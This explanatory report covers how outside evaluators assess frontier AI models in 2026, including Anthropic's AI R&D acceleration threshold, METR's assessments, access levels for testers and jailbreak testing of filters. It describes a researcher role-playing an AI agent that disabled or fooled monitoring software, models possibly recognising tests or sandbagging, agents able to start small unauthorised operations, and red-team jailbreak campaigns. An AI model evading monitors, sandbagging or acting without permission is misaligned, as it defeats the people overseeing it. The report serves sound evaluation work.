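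Anthropic plotted the models that had each set a new high on the index and split them at a break point. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier slope. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 20 points a year after it, the ratio would be 2. Anthropic put the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

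The range is wide because the later line depends on very few models. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because a different but equally reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

The index is most useful when it shows no acceleration, because that rules out AI having accelerated progress. Here it showed a clear acceleration, and most of the range was above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold therefore depended on showing that AI was not the cause.

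### From fourfold productivity to less than twofold progress

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. It also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have caused progress that happened before it existed. For the same reason, the index can't rule out that a model has sped up progress until its successors have appeared.

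Anthropic staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed these up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller or different than it had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it focused on claims in the model's favour and would have been less likely to find contributions that nobody had noticed.

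The most contestable step concerns productivity. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this gain would less than double overall progress because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

A simplified calculation shows why the gain shrinks. Suppose researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of finding better algorithms rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. If researchers become four times as productive, that pace doubles. If better algorithms normally account for half of all progress and larger training runs for the other half, overall progress speeds up by only 50%. To double overall progress, researchers would have to find better algorithms three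 times as fast, which would require them to be nine times as productive.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a similar model and arrives at about tenfold, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra works at METR but wrote it independently. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or around fortyfold.

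According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally estimate that they gain about twelvefold from internal models. That is enough to double progress by Cotra's estimate, but far too little by Anthropic's April estimate.

Both calculations start from people's impressions of their own productivity, which are unreliable. Counting code is more objective, but it measures volume rather than productivity. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The inference assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

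Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. The decision was reasonable given the evidence Anthropic described, though outsiders could check very little of that evidence.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged. In the public version of its second risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded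 2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October, and published the assessment on 5 November with much of the evidence redacted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main figures.

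| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| Overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not surprise METR |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. The wider range shows how much the answer also depends on the choice of method, so the interval alone understates the uncertainty. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier results understated its models' abilities, making its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

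The estimate draws partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that description much harder to defend and raise the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9.

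METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration's start in late 2025. Much of the evidence for the 80% figure is secret, so the figure is best treated as well-informed opinion.

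AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon, and METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. Cotra notes, however, that AI must help more and more just to maintain the current pace, because ideas get harder to find while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before.

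### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold acceleration, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

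Cotra goes further and argues that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra reads Anthropic's policy as requiring that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and that automated research be a plausible cause. METR's report supports the view that both conditions are met, although its estimated range for the speed of progress includes figures well below 2.

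Anthropic's position has moved closer to this view. Cotra reports that in early November the company told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, on 9 November, it released Claude Mythos 5.2. To claim that it is still below the threshold with that model or any successor, Anthropic would need to explain whether progress has not doubled or has doubled for reasons other than AI, since each explanation requires different evidence.

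The strongest argument for Anthropic's position is that its policy concerns a doubling of real progress, while METR measured benchmark scores. METR says that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that software or another model can grade, and that it might have compared recent progress with an unusually slow period. Its staff did not all agree. Mowshowitz notes, however, that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the team's expectations are unlikely to explain the finding.

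In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that progress has accelerated but disputes the cause. METR excluded growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also use computing power for experiments. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. A fourfold increase in both inputs multiplies progress by four, while a fourfold increase in labour alone multiplies it by only 2.1. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

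This is a good reason to distrust the 80% figure, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. A company that buys more computing power because AI can use it is arguably already in the feedback loop that Anthropic wants to detect. Even with a share of 40%, AI could still be a plausible cause of much of the acceleration. The evidence can't support a confident claim either way, because the estimates are so close to 2 and the errors are so large. A threshold meant to give early warning should count as crossed when the developer can't tell whether it has been.

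### Why measurement is getting harder

Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of METR's 20 November update that models' abilities in AI research are "getting harder to measure". One cause is a shortage of difficult tests. METR (2026) had warned in January that even its newly expanded task suite contained relatively few tasks hard enough for the latest models. Anthropic's index has the same problem, and METR noted in November that the company's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

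Longer tasks create additional problems for evaluators. To calculate a time horizon, they need to know how long the tasks take people, and Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to human baselines and difficulty estimates. Open-ended research also has no answer key, so experts have to judge the results. Cheating makes results less certain too, as it did when METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

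A 270-hour task would take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks. Over those weeks, a time horizon that doubles every 4.2 months would grow by about 30%. Evaluators can instead study how fast a developer's research is progressing, as METR did at Anthropic, but the developer holds most of the data they need.

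## Bringing in outside evaluators

Most outside evaluation depends on the developer's cooperation. METR, for example, could estimate the pace of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic opened its records. Developers invite outsiders partly for their specialist knowledge, such as Apollo Research's on scheming and SecureBio's on biological threats. Outsiders also have no model to release, so governments and customers have more reason to trust their findings than the developer's.

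Outsiders can check how a developer interprets its own results. METR, for example, agreed with the low risk rating in Anthropic's February report on automated research but did not think the report adequately supported it. People inside a company have little reason to challenge an argument when they believe its conclusion, but the company may later reuse a weak argument for a riskier model.

Outsiders also find practical faults. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an AI agent trying to evade the company's monitoring software. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

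### Access, information and time

What outside evaluators can learn depends on their access to the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the options for each and combines them into three access levels.

With black-box access, testers can only send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. They may still get a helpful-only version with the filters off. Grey-box access also lets them train the model on their own examples and see the probability it gives to each possible next token. Testers would need this level of access to train the model on the test task as a way to counter sandbagging. White-box access lets them inspect and change the model's internal activity.

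A short test is more precise if testers can see the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to a multiple-choice question 20% of the time. If testers ask it ten times, they will get about two right answers, and their estimate of the success rate will have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/10), or about 13 percentage points. If they can see the probabilities, they can read off the 20% directly. This works less well if the model reasons at length first, because its answer then depends on the reasoning it happens to write.

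Information about the model helps testers interpret their results. If they know the system prompt, for example, they can tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because its instructions forbade it. Developers can also share their own test results, in varying detail. OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's. Full reports and transcripts would let outsiders look for mistakes in the developer's method.

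Testers with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, build a good scaffold or repeat runs that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A longer window takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much in those weeks that the testers' version no longer represents the released one.

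| | Access level 1 | Access level 2 | Access level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and the model's reasoning | Adds further training, token probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds full access to internal activity and to the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, how safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
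| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the result |
| Main security cost | A malicious tester could misuse a helpful-only version | Probabilities can reveal a model's size and design | Testers might reconstruct some of the model's parameters |

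Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the European code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The code doesn't define the phrases in these terms, so a developer could reasonably disagree with the match.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, with token probabilities, testers can get a precise result from fewer runs, which helps when they are short of time. But a large set of internal documents is of little use to testers who have only a week, and no amount of documentation will reveal a hidden behaviour that shows up only in the model's internal activity.

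Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could offer level 2 now. The evidence for this is fairly good, since companies have previously provided several parts of level 2, including further training and token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters. The case for level 3 is more speculative. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods find more problems came from open models.

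### A week with a model and eleven weeks in a company

Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, well short of the 20 business days in even the lowest access level. The model showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised them as tests. To investigate, Apollo would have needed time to write less recognisable tests, or access to the model's internal activity.

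More time with the finished model would have solved only part of the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to place evaluators inside companies, but the example supports it, since the main model involved was never meant for release.

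METR's assessment of Anthropic was closer to what Apollo had in mind. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or roughly 27 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

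This access let METR estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which no test of a single model could have measured. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they relied on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

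Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves. This matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Another evaluator might have interpreted it differently.

Deep access does not always lead to heavy redaction. METR reported that in its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The study found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small operation without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says its broad access let it state that limit without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

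### Who can publish, and who pays

A developer's control over publication affects how much readers can learn from a report. Three arrangements from autumn 2026 show how much the terms differ.

| Work | What the evaluators could use | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part, but did neither |
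| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and conversations with staff | May request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic reviewed their text. That is reassuring about this report. But if a developer can veto reports, the public sees only the ones it allowed, and a run of favourable reports might mean that it blocked the unfavourable ones.

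Anthropic has since given up its veto. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work at the company with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic can't block their findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive material.

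OpenAI's terms for Apollo further limit what Apollo can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that a team of six will spend four months on the work and publish two reports. The team can't publish anything it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but they also let it withhold confirmation of accurate but embarrassing remarks.

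Another of OpenAI's four new partners, the interpretability company Goodfire, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge the result. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

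Payment from developers is the most obvious conflict of interest, and METR largely avoids it. Donations fund METR, and its *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It took no money from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR discloses that several developers give it access and tokens for its wider research. It could afford to buy tokens, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

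Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

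METR has publicly said that Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate and that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold. This partly addresses the complaint about ties, but not the complaint about authority. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

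Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Many people in the movement consider advanced AI a grave danger, so critics might expect evaluators with ties to it to exaggerate the risk. However, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which does not fit that suspicion well.

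Having more evaluators would ease many of these problems, because a developer could choose people without close ties and replace those who had them. For now, the same few organisations do much of the work. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its teams are small. Money alone won't quickly fix the shortage, because evaluators need to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, and many people with that knowledge work for developers. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio could supply the outside check on biological findings that reviewers missed in the assessment of Mythos 5.1.

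### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an excellent evaluation does little good if the developer ignores it. In November 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, the first large count of what companies do with outside findings. The study's first author, Stephen Casper, also worked on the access levels described above.

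The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

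The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

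Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings for which the study recorded no response, since a company might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without saying who found the fault. If companies had quietly acted on 60 of these 154 findings, the true response rate would be 85 in 179, or 47%, but the study would still have reported 14%. The study also relied on judgement to decide which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate.

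The study does support the narrower conclusion that the public usually can't tell whether an outside warning changed anything. This is partly the companies' choice, since they could describe a fix in general terms without revealing how to exploit the fault. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes. Evaluators could adopt part of this without a new law by asking developers to agree in advance to publish a reply to each serious finding.

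### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some things from outsiders and from the public. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions may serve safety as well as commercial interests, because speeding up a rival leaves everyone less time to prepare. But readers can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

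Evaluators can leak information by accident. Those who work with several developers may carry know-how from one to another, and attackers may find a small non-profit easier to break into than a large company. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident revealed anything sensitive, but it called both near misses and increased its spending on security.

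Evaluators reply that careful handling can reduce these risks without cutting off access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. Charnock and colleagues add methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file someone opens, and supervised reading rooms. Testers can also run many grey-box and some white-box tests while the model stays on the developer's servers. These measures take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not have enough people who know how to set them up.

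OpenAI also defends its limits by saying that no standards exist yet for evaluators who work inside a company. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list.

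OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A cautious start is defensible for a pilot, but employees often know about undocumented problems, and they may be less frank if the company has to approve the conversation. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

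Evaluators disagree about how much evidence the public needs to see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public reports. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four such claims, including one that models have not tried to subvert the company's intentions during internal use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for this, because companies rarely make claims that anyone can cleanly check and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can argue about it and eventually agree on standards.

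Cotra's argument applies well to the acceleration at Anthropic, where experts disagree about what the data mean and secrecy keeps most of them from contributing. It applies less well to evidence about weapons, which must stay secret, though a second evaluator could repeat the tests behind it in private. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

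### How to read a claim of external testing

Suppose a developer announces that "independent experts tested the model before release and found no serious risks". The experts may have spent a week questioning a version that refused most of their questions, or a month working with a helpful-only version and the developer's own transcripts. The announcement would be much more useful if it read: "Five biologists from an outside organisation tested a helpful-only version of the released model for 20 business days. They read our full test results, chose their own tests and published their report without our approval. We redacted two passages, and they say neither affected their conclusions."

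The second version lets a reader judge how much weight to give a clean result, though the reader still needs the evaluators' own report. That report should list the threats they examined, because a group that studied deception has no findings about biological weapons. It should also separate what the evaluators measured from what the developer told them, and explain what they could not test. Evaluators who only review the argument in the developer's risk report, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, have not tested the model.

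Readers also need to know who paid for the evaluation, whether the evaluators depend on the developer for future access, and whether the developer could have blocked an unfavourable report. If the evaluators had something to lose by reporting a problem, a favourable finding deserves less weight and an unfavourable one deserves more, though neither is necessarily wrong. If they did report a problem, the developer should say what it changed and whether anyone outside the company tested the fix.

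## Deciding on release and preparing safeguards

Outside evaluators can criticise a developer's reasoning, but the developer decides whether to release the model. It has to weigh what the model could do without safeguards against how well the safeguards work. Suppose 20 groups want to carry out some attack, and each has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 5% chance with it. Releasing the model without safeguards would add 0.8 successful attacks on average (20 × 4%). If safeguards keep 19 of the 20 groups from getting useful help, the release would add only 0.04.

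Nobody knows these numbers for a real weapon, so developers usually describe the remaining risk in words. In June 2026, after deciding to filter advanced biology out of the public version of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that a determined, well-resourced state could still have "a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritising this, so it rated the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons low, though higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. The rating depends partly on what states intend to do, which tests of the model can't measure.

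### Who writes the assessment and who decides

At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and write a report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report.

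The policy also provides some checks on these two people. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the trust can request an outside review. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. A full outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. The dispute over whether a model has crossed that threshold therefore also affects how much outside review Anthropic must accept.

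Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company is replacing, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Under Google's 2025 framework, the company could not generally release a model that had reached a critical level until a corporate governance body approved its safety case. Unless a government intervenes, these companies make the final decisions themselves.

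### From safety levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied levels of ability to fixed sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, which includes filters against weapons requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

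In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its ASL-3 protections but turned many of the stronger measures planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports that month, starting with its *Risk Report* (2026). These reports cover all its public models and some internal ones, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also sets public goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress towards them.

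Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found the fixed levels ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. No company could achieve some of the planned safeguards on its own. RAND, a research organisation, describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". And if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead.

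Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), largely accept this reasoning. They point out that burdensome fixed requirements gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached the next level. The old commitment was also weaker than it seemed, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. They would rather have a company explain its limits than retain a promise it won't honor.

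They also see drawbacks. Without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and admitting to such risks in a report would cause less alarm than a pause. Other companies may weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

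Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Both promises require good evidence about competitors, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack this evidence.

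The fixed levels had one clear success, since Anthropic credits them with pushing it to develop its weapons filters. A recommendation to the industry puts less pressure on Anthropic's own engineers. But the company's Risk Reports have disclosed facts that it had reason to keep quiet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first, but says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they have revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. Outsiders now know more about the risks Anthropic has accepted but less about what would make it stop.

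### Restricted and filtered releases

Anthropic was worried enough about Claude Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had held such a review. It then kept the model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. In April 2026, it started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

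Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra filters, while Mythos 5 was available only to vetted users and had some filters removed. The table compares their access and safeguards.

| Release | Users | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Glasswing partners | Cybersecurity use only; filters against weapons requests |
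| Fable 5 (June) | General public | Filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Glasswing partners | Cyber filters removed |
| Biology access (planned in June) | A small number of vetted researchers | Biology and chemistry filters removed; cyber filters kept |

Splitting one model this way lets a developer match the safeguards to the user. A biologist can work on a new therapy without getting an unrestricted hacking tool. This depends on careful vetting, because someone who steals an approved account, or who gets approved despite having bad intentions, faces fewer filters.

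Fable 5's cyber filters work in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model. Their combined results determine whether to block the request. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told.

Anthropic reported that its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Most alarms are probably false, because few users are attackers. Suppose one session in 100,000 is malicious, and the filters catch every malicious session but trigger in 5% of all sessions. In a million sessions they would trigger 50,000 times, but only ten of those sessions would be malicious. In the other 49,990, an answer from a weaker model would inconvenience users much less than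 a refusal. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers regained access to Mythos 5 first, and general access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Government officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

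OpenAI later launched GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical for cyberattack, the highest rating it gives. A Critical rating therefore means that a model needs stronger safeguards, but OpenAI can still release it.

### Testing the safeguards

Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get around them. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to help with one harmful task, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all harmful tasks, which makes it much more useful to an attacker.

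A failed attack is evidence of a good safeguard only if the model could otherwise have done the task. Anthropic therefore chose cyber tasks that its earlier models could usually complete. It then had an AI attacker try to get Fable 5 to do them, with up to 400 turns and the ability to go back whenever a filter blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is a large improvement, but the 5% comes from one automated attacker on mostly simple tasks, so it is not an estimate of the share of real attackers who would succeed.

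In a public contest with cash rewards, participants also attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with similar filters. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two task-specific jailbreaks but no universal one. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreak. These submissions were not independent, because the same people tried related ideas. If they had been, the rule for zero successes would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.15%. Real attackers may also be able to fully automate their attacks and return to an earlier point after a block, which participants could not do.

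Specialists made more progress. Within a few hours, AISI's testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. The firm Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, which had similar filters, to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt its method to the final version of the filters.

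Anthropic expects its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. A fair test of this strategy would also measure how quickly Anthropic notices and stops a successful attack, which scores for resisting jailbreaks don't cover.

The dispute over the June shutdown was about how good safeguards need to be. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models for such findings would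 halt new releases across the industry. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is a good argument, because a jailbreak adds little danger when other public models can already do what it unlocks. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public could not compare the two accounts.

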